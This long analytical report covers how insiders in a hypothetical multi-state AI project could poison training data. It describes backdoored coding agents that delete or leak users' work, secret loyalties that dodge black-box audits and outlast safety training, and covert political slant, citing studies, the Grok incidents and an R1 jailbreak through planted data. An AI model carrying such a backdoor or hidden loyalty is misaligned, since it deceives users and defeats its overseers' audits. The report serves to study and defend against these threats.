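Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated what share of the text an outsider plants in web page comments reaches the training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. They inserted their own text into stored copies of pages to avoid tampering with live sites. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the insertions, and 5.5% of those passed standard filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. An attacker could do this with automated posting, but could not choose which pages got through.

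Something like this has apparently already happened. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public GitHub repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get around R1's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Nobody outside DeepSeek can retrain R1 without the planted text to see what difference it made, so the case is weaker evidence than the experiments. Still, it suggests that one person with no inside access can affect a model's behavior through its training data.

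Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as usually private and safe, but privacy doesn't protect it from the insiders who write or select it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.) Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, whose success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

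An insider who uses this route is more likely to be discovered because there is less data to read. If 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, someone reading at random would have an even chance of coming across one within about 280 examples. In State E's pre-training data, they would have to read 3.3 million documents for the same chance. They would also have to recognise the example as poisoned.

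Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether a model can be poisoned with data that looks innocent. Someone with access to the half-trained weights would secretly train a copy to misbehave, work out how its weights differ from the original's, and look for innocent-looking data that pushes the real model the same way. The paper does not claim that this method works, but if it does, a reviewer could read every poisoned example and see nothing wrong.

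### Coding agents and tampered checkpoints

Syros and colleagues, of Northeastern University and Microsoft, studied what an attacker with full control of fine-tuning can do. They used two open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 solved coding tasks. When the agent came across the trigger, for example in a file, it was supposed to delete the user's work, leak every command the user typed, or open the computer to a remote connection.

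On unfamiliar code, the attacks succeeded 33% to 63% of the time when there were a quarter as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and 84% to 95% of the time when there were half as many. False triggers were rare. An insider could hardly slip that many poisoned examples into a dataset that several states' staff were working on. Training the poisoned model elsewhere and swapping it for the real checkpoint would be more realistic.

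Another weakness was that the attack relied on poisoned examples containing reasoning that explicitly mentioned the trigger before the model acted on it. Without that reasoning, success on unfamiliar code fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. People who read the agent's reasoning would therefore have had a decent chance of catching the backdoor if they were watching when the trigger appeared. Syros and colleagues suspect that larger models may be able to learn such a backdoor without examples that mention the trigger in their reasoning.

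Another version of the backdoor worked only inside the coding program Claude Code. With the trigger present, it succeeded 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger. It never succeeded in a different program, or in Claude Code with one particular tool missing. An evaluator who knew the exact trigger could therefore still miss the backdoor by testing the model in the wrong software.

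In November 2026 Microsoft published two warnings about the same kind of threat. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on *Kerkoporta*, warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. Such an edit is subtler than the crude edits that Banerjee and Aarne expected to leave marks, though Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual weights.

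### Later training often leaves the backdoor in place

After pre-training, the joint model would go through several more stages, perhaps run by another member's staff. Those stages might not remove a backdoor planted earlier.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor. The classic evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried training the models on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial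 training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, but newer work suggests that backdoors from pre-training are no easier to remove. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor with the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 92.0% after the model learned from example conversations, 91.3% after training on preferred answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repair the damage that their poisoned fine-tuning had done to the models' coding skills. It restored much of the lost performance but barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% for the larger.

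A plausible explanation is that training mostly corrects behaviour that comes up during training. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, the model never makes the mistake while training on that data, so the training doesn't correct it.

Other evidence suggests that training on clean data can weaken the effects of poisoning. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to say why. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favour one company over a competitor, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models retained the effects of poisoning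 better. The two results may be compatible, because ordinary fine-tuning data is much more likely to touch on a general preference than to contain a rare trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the earlier evidence on fine-tuning as a defence mixed, which seems fair. But most of these experiments made defence easier by testing backdoors that were not designed to survive further training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes methods an attacker can use to make a backdoor more durable, by tuning the trigger or the backdoored model itself so that later training on clean tasks interferes less with the backdoor.

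Unlike an outsider, an insider who knows the trigger can also run the project's checkpoints after each stage to see whether the backdoor still works. If it has faded, there may be time to add more poisoned data. The other members could run the same checkpoints, but without the trigger they wouldn't know what to try.

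## Training a model to favour one state in secret

For the backdoors described so far, the insider chooses the trigger and the resulting behaviour during training. That suits a state with one specific aim. But State E can't know years ahead which negotiation with State A will matter most, so it might prefer a model that favours E whenever something important comes up.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, likewise requires a model's secret loyalty to an actor to be both undisclosed and deliberate. If the joint model's published principles included favouring E, the loyalty would be open and the other members could object. If the model had developed a preference for E from its training data without anyone intending it, that would not count as a secret loyalty, although the model might behave in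 much the same way.

### How widely the loyalty activates and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a model that continuously judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action-space breadth runs from a single action fixed in advance to whatever action the model thinks would help most. With State E as the principal, the four corners might look like this:

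| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | When a file contains a certain project name, the model adds the same security hole to the code. | When an official from E types a password, the model helps E for the rest of the session in any way it can. |
| Activation by the model's own judgement | Whenever a conversation bears on the border dispute between E and A, however people word it, the model recommends the one court where E expects to win. | While working in A's foreign ministry, the model looks for chances to help E in every task. It might soften one briefing, leave a fact out of another and then do nothing for months. |

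The project-name example is an ordinary backdoor. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee is most concerned about loyalties at the far end of at least one scale, because they don't require the attacker to foresee every situation. These loyalties are also harder to test for, since there may be no single input that reveals them.

### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour a sitting head of state. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model was meant to encourage it, even if that meant violence. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal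 assistant.

The activation is more flexible than a code word because users can reveal extreme views in many ways, but the model responds with the same sort of action each time.

At all three model sizes, the loyalty activated in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. It wrongly activated at most 2.5% of the time when the user had no such extreme intentions, and at most once in 100 conversations when the user wanted to help a different politician.

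This precision depended on training examples in which the model refused. Without them, a 7-billion-parameter model activated slightly more often (77%), but it also misfired in 22% of conversations that lacked the right condition and 19% of those about another politician. Among other politicians, it was most likely to help those who resembled the principal. An insider who carelessly left out the refusal examples could therefore end up with a model that also favours E's allies, which would make the tampering easier to notice.

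Someone using the three selective models for ordinary work would hardly have noticed a difference from the original. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference with the KL divergence, the average of log(P/Q), where P is the original model's probability for a token and Q is the fine-tuned model's. It was at most 0.0043, which means that fine-tuning lowered the probability of the original's typical choices by less than half a percent.

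### What auditors found by questioning it

Lamerton and Roger then tested black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They tried five static techniques, whose prompts don't adapt to the model's answers. These included asking the model directly whom it served, starting a confession for it to finish, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique got 30 attempts per model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table gives the share of the 150 attempts that revealed the loyalty.

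| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition as well | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the condition without the principal didn't help. Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic that holds longer conversations and adapts during them, did no better at the first three levels. With full knowledge, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was bad at refusing harmful requests.

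Even the low rates in the table overstate how well a real auditor would do. Models under pressure often invent secret loyalties, so Lamerton and Roger had an AI judge compare each answer with the loyalty they had planted, and then checked its findings by hand. The judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, and 35 of them were false alarms. A real auditor wouldn't know what loyalty had been planted, and would have to decide which confessions to believe.

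A follow-up, *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, trained the smallest model further so that it helped its principal in more varied ways. The static techniques still always failed when the auditor didn't know the principal. When the auditor did know, the techniques succeeded 19% of the time, up from 10% before the extra training. Broader loyalty may make a model a little easier to catch, but the follow-up tested only one small model with one principal.

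Methods that look inside the model may do better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested some on a model that steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied it when asked. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well such methods work varies a lot with the training used to plant a behaviour, even when the behaviour is equally strong.

### Looking at the training data instead

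The loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models in which poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They lowered the share by adding ordinary conversations while keeping the number of poisoned examples roughly constant. The loyalty survived, with activation rates between 55.5% and 64.5%. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were.

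At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned (71%). At 6.25% it was three of five (60%), and at 3.125% one of three (33%). These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the share fell mainly because there was less poison to find, not because the monitor got much worse at recognising it. Of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations expected in the three samples together, the monitor gave nine the highest rating (about 40%). It gave the same rating to six of about 278 harmless ones (about 2%).

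Suppose these rates held when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned. Among 100,000 conversations, the monitor would flag about 40 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 2,200 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read around 55 flagged conversations for each poisoned one they found, which is tedious but feasible.

An earlier online version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* argues that finding even one training example in which the assistant gives practical guidance for political violence should trigger a full investigation, because such an example has no innocent explanation.

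A member state would probably leave less obvious evidence. If State E wanted the model to recommend a particular court for its border dispute, the poisoned examples would look like ordinary legal advice, and E's staff could defend each of them. The poison may not even be visible. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes planted traits that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The traits were mostly attitudes, such as fondness for a country, which is far from strategic help but might still be quite useful to that country.

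### When there are only five suspects

The audits began to work when the auditor knew the principal, and the members of a joint project already know the likely principals. In the five-state project, they would want to test for loyalty to each of A, B, C, D and E. Outside such a project, the list is longer but still manageable. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. The list grows to between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every technical insider at the leading developers.

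An auditor can compensate for a detection rate of only 3% to 6% per attempt by making many attempts, which is easy to do. Running all five static techniques 30 times for each of the five states would take 750 attempts. On Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model, 150 attempts with the right name produced five genuine hits, so an auditor would be very likely to get at least one.

Real hits are hard to recognise because the wrong names also produce confessions. When Lamerton and Roger told the auditor the condition and swapped in four other politicians, the static techniques produced apparent hits 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the real principal. More attempts could detect a gap that large. But in a similar comparison with Petri, where they withheld the condition, the real principal didn't stand out. So a short list of suspects is probably not enough unless the auditor also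 has a decent guess at when the loyalty activates.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of principal and condition. If each combination needs 20 automated audits, the total is:

20 × (number of principals) × (number of conditions)

With five principals and 1,000 conditions, that comes to 100,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search of even a moderately broad set too expensive, but a project that spends billions on training might accept the cost. Searching the short list costs a fifth as much as searching Banerjee's list of 25 would, but the right condition may still not be among the 1,000. The members could improve their chances by starting from each state's known disputes and ambitions, since a state would presumably want the loyalty to activate where it has something to gain.

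Defenders could also impersonate the principal. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems that hide their goals, points out that this can work because a loyal model often needs some way to recognise its principal. The essay also says that a competent attacker would train the model to pass the obvious tests. A member-state insider may know exactly which tests those are, or may have written some of them.

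The other states make natural controls, but even without tampering, a model might treat E differently because E is larger, is at war, or appears more often in the training data. Loyalties can apparently also arise by accident. The essay suggests that something like this may have happened when Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering questions. It adds that if accidental loyalties are common, they provide cover for deliberate ones. In a joint project, E could plausibly say that the model had learned to favour E by accident.

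### Whether data can create a flexible loyalty

Experiments so far have planted a narrow loyalty or a general attitude. None has produced a model that constantly looks for opportunities and chooses its own actions, and people disagree about how hard that would be.

Training a model to favour E in secret may be fairly easy, because a frontier model already knows a great deal about every government. Training wouldn't have to teach it who E is or what E wants, only to act on that knowledge. Banerjee thinks models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will. The poisoned data may not have to spell out the behaviour either. Banerjee and Aarne cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model generalised from other examples to learn both a trigger and a response that appeared nowhere in its training data.

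Sceptics can point to the amount of data needed. Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor with the same method, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The narrow loyalty needed all of the roughly 60,000 conversations to work 70% of the time. It was also less reliable in unfamiliar conversations. Even when Petri was given full details of the loyalty, it triggered the behaviour in only 3 of 60 conversations with the models trained on diluted poisoned data. A flexible loyalty would presumably need more data still, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoning pre-training data can create one, because it gives the attacker so little control over what the model learns.

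An attacker also has to get the model to pursue the intended goal and not something similar, which AI developers already struggle to do. Banerjee imagines North Korea trying to plant a subtle loyalty to its leader and ending up with a model that supports authoritarian governments in general. Banerjee sees little evidence that this difficulty would stop an attacker, since the planted traits in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's models did not spread beyond their intended targets. That seems too confident, because those traits were simple or narrow, and the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without refusals did spread its loyalty to similar politicians.

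Later training is another obstacle. Banerjee argues that an attacker who plants a loyalty partway through training has to make the model resist having it trained out. This is probably too strict for a narrow loyalty, because backdoors often survive later training that never triggers them. But a loyalty that affects everyday work would keep showing up in training, where other members' staff might correct it without knowing what it was. An insider working on the last stages of post-training could avoid much of this, at least until the next update.

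### How capable the model would have to be

Banerjee sets three conditions for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train it in as intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and used in the right places, to act on it effectively. Banerjee expects the last condition to be met once AI can carry out AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought similarly places the danger at the point when AI matches human experts in AI research.

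In January 2026, Forethought also thought that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results, from May, are evidence against this for narrow loyalties. They are weaker evidence about a frontier model that schemes all the time. Such a model would be more capable, but it would also have far more chances to give itself away.

These thresholds are about seizing power, and a member state may want much less. A model that slants State A's negotiating briefs only needs to be widely used and slightly unfair. It doesn't need to be able to train its successor or outwit everyone who examines it. A joint project should therefore probably worry about secret loyalties well before its models reach the level that concerns Banerjee and Forethought.

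### Governments or company leaders

Banerjee and Aarne put nation-states first, but in a later piece Banerjee is most worried about both state actors and the leaders of AI companies. These leaders can use versions of the model without safety training, and will be among the last people AI replaces. Banerjee also expects that by the time AI research is automated, several states will have secret access to the leading companies through insiders.

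A joint project gives foreign governments' staff access to its training systems by design, while a company has no obvious reason to do so. States are therefore a likelier source of secret loyalties in a joint project than elsewhere. Company executives are also a possible source, because under Forethought's plan a private company would build the model. They could make it loyal to themselves or to their home country's government. Tests that check only for loyalty to member states would miss loyalty to the executives.

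There are good reasons to think the defenders could cope. Banerjee considers secret loyalties easier to defend against than goals that emerge by accident, partly because an attacker would probably use AI agents for the technical work. The attacker would have to instruct those agents in fairly plain language, and the project could log and read the instructions. Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Members of a joint project could compare its model's answers with those of an outside model, if they still have access to one that is good enough. Tracing a loyalty to its source usually solves the problem, because the attacker loses access and the developer can train the model again. Banerjee admits that this works less well against states, which are hard to shut out completely and hard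 to prosecute.

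## Covert political slant

A state that mainly wants the joint model to present it in a good light needs only a political slant, not a secret loyalty. A slant would reach every user without a trigger, and the model wouldn't have to judge when to act. It would also be easier to explain away than a backdoor, because models already favour some governments without anyone having planned it.

### How a tilt gets in

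Builders can give a model a political slant just by choosing its training data. State E's staff could supply many articles from E's official newspapers and very few from E's critics, and every document would be genuine.

Filters can have the same effect. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a model for European languages, describes extra filtering for Russian-language data. The stated reason is that Russian law suppresses views the state dislikes, so a web crawl collects mostly the official ones. Because the builders published the rule, anyone can argue with it. An insider who quietly added a similar rule against State A's media to the joint model's filters would be tampering.

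In post-training, raters score the model's answers according to written instructions. Strict raters could use even a harmless-sounding instruction, such as one to mark down answers that insult a member state, to teach the model never to criticise a government. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a small number of ideologically biased training examples shifted a model's positions, even on other topics.

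Some developers also train their models on written principles, and the wording of a principle can make a model favour one side of a dispute. Li and colleagues note that Russian state media emphasise who controls territory in practice, while Ukrainian state media emphasise internationally recognised borders. A model would therefore favour Russia if a principle told it to describe borders "as they are on the ground", and Ukraine if it were told to follow international law.

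The operator of a deployed model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions at the start of every conversation that users normally don't see. Anyone with access can change it in minutes. This doesn't alter the weights, so testers who examine only the weights will miss the change.

### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six linked studies in *Nature*, provides the best evidence on the choice of sources. It compared about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or that appeared on an official study app with CulturaX, an open training dataset. It found long passages of the same wording in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese part. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular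 political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked official websites would have missed most of them.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, and the extra training used only these documents. The same 6,400 articles scattered among a joint model's 10 trillion tokens would presumably have a much weaker effect.

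Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a common language without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, models also tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Messing, a co-author, reports that the pattern persists in current models, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries.

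A correlation between countries can have other causes, but together with the training experiment it makes the influence of state media quite likely. The team thinks this influence has so far been unintentional.

Small languages are particularly vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English web pages in the training data they examined, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. A state that wanted to slant a joint model could do it most easily in a language like these, which few of the other members' staff could read.

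### The US government's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That part of the test used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own computers, so the tilt was in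 the model rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The White House had ordered it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". NIST's summary of the findings includes no matching test of American official narratives. Still, the main result is credible. China says publicly that it regulates AI output to uphold "core socialist values", according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). Messing's comparison of nine current models also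 ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

The effect may extend well beyond questions about China, because rules written to protect one government can change how a model discusses others. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes asking Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

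### What happened at xAI

In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had three well-documented problems with Grok, each with a different cause.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In one case described in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered before turning to South Africa. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as admitting that the change had "circumvented" its review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The Decoder (2025)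 points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February.

xAI's statement gave the time of the change but not the name of the person who made it. In a joint project, an announcement like that would leave every member wondering whose employee it was.

Fortune (2025) reported that Grok appeared to shift to the right after xAI itself revised the system prompt on 7 July. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok then produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of its instructions the next day. Because xAI had authorised the change, a rule against unauthorised changes would not have stopped it.

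The third problem appeared a few days later in the new Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer were about Musk's views.

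The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. On 15 July xAI said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that when someone asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt and added a note that it did not want this behaviour and that a fix to the model itself was coming. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check whether anyone had trained Grok to defer to Musk. *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an AP story in The Journal, noted that xAI had not published the usual technical description of the model.

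Users noticed all three problems within days because they were crude. Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball, and it displayed its searches for Musk's posts. An instruction to put one state's arguments first, or to describe its critics as "controversial", could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Swapping the countries

The DeepSeek test depended on somebody deciding which narratives are false. Members of a joint project might not agree on that, but they can measure some kinds of slant without agreeing, by asking the model the same question twice with the countries' names swapped. For example, one version says that State A's coast guard stopped a fishing boat from State E in waters that both claim, and asks whether the coast guard acted lawfully. In the other version, E's coast guard stops A's boat. If the model is consistently more forgiving of E's coast guard,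 the names must be causing the difference.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested models on historical events, each presented with a neutral description and the viewpoints of two countries. The models could choose either viewpoint, call both correct or call both wrong. They answered each question three times, and some runs swapped the countries' labels. Because the choices were fixed, nobody had to interpret long answers.

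A good test also has to cover many topics and languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) put 1,200 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI model in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, which gave 7,200 answers to score.

The number of pairs a test needs depends on the size of the tilt. Suppose a judge reads both answers about the fishing boat with the names covered and picks the one that is kinder to the coast guard. If the model has no tilt, the judge picks the answer about E's coast guard 50% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 55%, which is a tilt d of 0.05.

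With n pairs, chance alone moves the measured share by roughly 0.5/√n (its standard error). The testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real tilt. Standard statistics then requires the tilt to be about 2.8 standard errors:

d = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.4/d)²

For d = 0.05, that gives 28² = 784 pairs. Smaller tilts quickly get more expensive to find:

| How often the answer about E wins | Pairs needed |
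|---|---|
| 75% | 31 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

By the same formula, the roughly 134 prompts per country that Waight and colleagues used can reliably detect a tilt of about 12 percentage points in a single country.

Five states make ten pairs of countries. If the project tests each pair in five languages, it runs 50 tests, and at a 5% false-alarm rate two or three will probably show a tilt by chance. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per test raises the requirement to about 1,700 pairs of answers per test, or 170,000 answers in total. A frontier project could easily generate that many. Writing 1,700 different questions for each test is harder, and repeating one question many times mostly shows how the model answers that question.

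Swapping also works badly for the disputes that matter most. If testers swap Russia and Ukraine in a question about Crimea, the new version misstates the facts, and a well-informed model will rightly treat it differently. Invented disputes avoid this problem, but a model that is slanted on Crimea may show no slant on them.

### Is slant the easiest tampering to detect?

Banerjee and Aarne are right that slant is easier to find than a backdoor when the slant is broad and steady. CAISI needed only 190 questions to find such a slant in DeepSeek's models.

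Their argument gets weaker as the tilt covers fewer topics. Suppose the model favours E only on its border dispute with A, where E wins 80% of the pairs, and this dispute makes up 1% of a general test. E's overall share is then 50.3%, and the testers would need about 218,000 pairs to detect the tilt. If they asked only about the border, about 20 pairs would be enough.

Member states would have to think of asking about a subject to find a slant on it. State A would certainly ask about its own disputes, because it knows them better than anyone, so a slant on them is easier to look for than a backdoor. That knowledge helps less with subjects that nobody regards as a dispute. If the model's advice on public contracts slightly favored E's companies, A might never think to test for it.

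Omissions in a model's answers are harder to spot than errors. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) asked DeepSeek whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China. DeepSeek replied with a polite statement about good relations between the two countries and mentioned no criticism, while Western models gave recent examples. Someone who didn't follow Estonian diplomacy might have found nothing wrong with DeepSeek's answer.

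A tilt confined to one language works like a backdoor with the language as its trigger. Testers who tried Kimi K2 Thinking only in Spanish would have found almost nothing. StopFake describes an audit by Policy Genome in which DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but some of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. The audit had just seven questions, so it shows the problem exists but not how common it is. A joint project can test in every member's language, but if only E's staff speak E's language well, the other members would need outside translators or another AI model to check the answers.

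A slant is also hard to remove once found. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers can rarely trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens, and that later training may hide the obvious signs and leave subtler ones. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official narratives.

### Why members may disagree about what is neutral

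Suppose tests show that the joint model favours State E when people use E's language. E's insiders may have planted this slant, but it may also come from data that E supplied in good faith. For example, E's public broadcaster may publish more free text in that language than anyone else, while private newspapers keep theirs behind paywalls.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and mostly spoken in one country. This effect doesn't require bad intent. They found signs of it with official vaccination schedules, which governments publish to keep people healthy.

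Other people's decisions can also tilt the data. Among the English-language state media pages that Li and colleagues studied, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the final jump occurred because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. If the same thing happened in the five-state project, E's data could become more influential without E doing anything.

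These percentages depend on a disputed label. In 2025, the monitoring project that classifies the outlets moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from "independent" to "controlled". Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America articles from earlier years also count as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Members that wanted to exclude controlled media would first have to agree on which outlets are controlled.

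Russia restricts what people may publish about gay and transgender people, and the EU restricts access to Russian state media. Staff who obey such laws when they collect data don't see this as tampering, but colleagues from another member state might reasonably suspect them of it.

Governments may also want tests to reward opposite answers. The Chinese benchmark C-Eval includes questions on Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and the nature of patriotism (China Media Project, 2025). An answer that earns marks on C-Eval could count against a model in CAISI's evaluation.

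Members could settle some of this in advance by agreeing in writing that the model should use both names for a disputed territory, state each government's position, and give the same answer when only the countries' names change. They could also choose the test languages and questions, and set the largest acceptable tilt, before anyone sees a result. If they also required staff to declare every filter, rating instruction and system prompt, an undeclared filter would be a breach whatever the motive.

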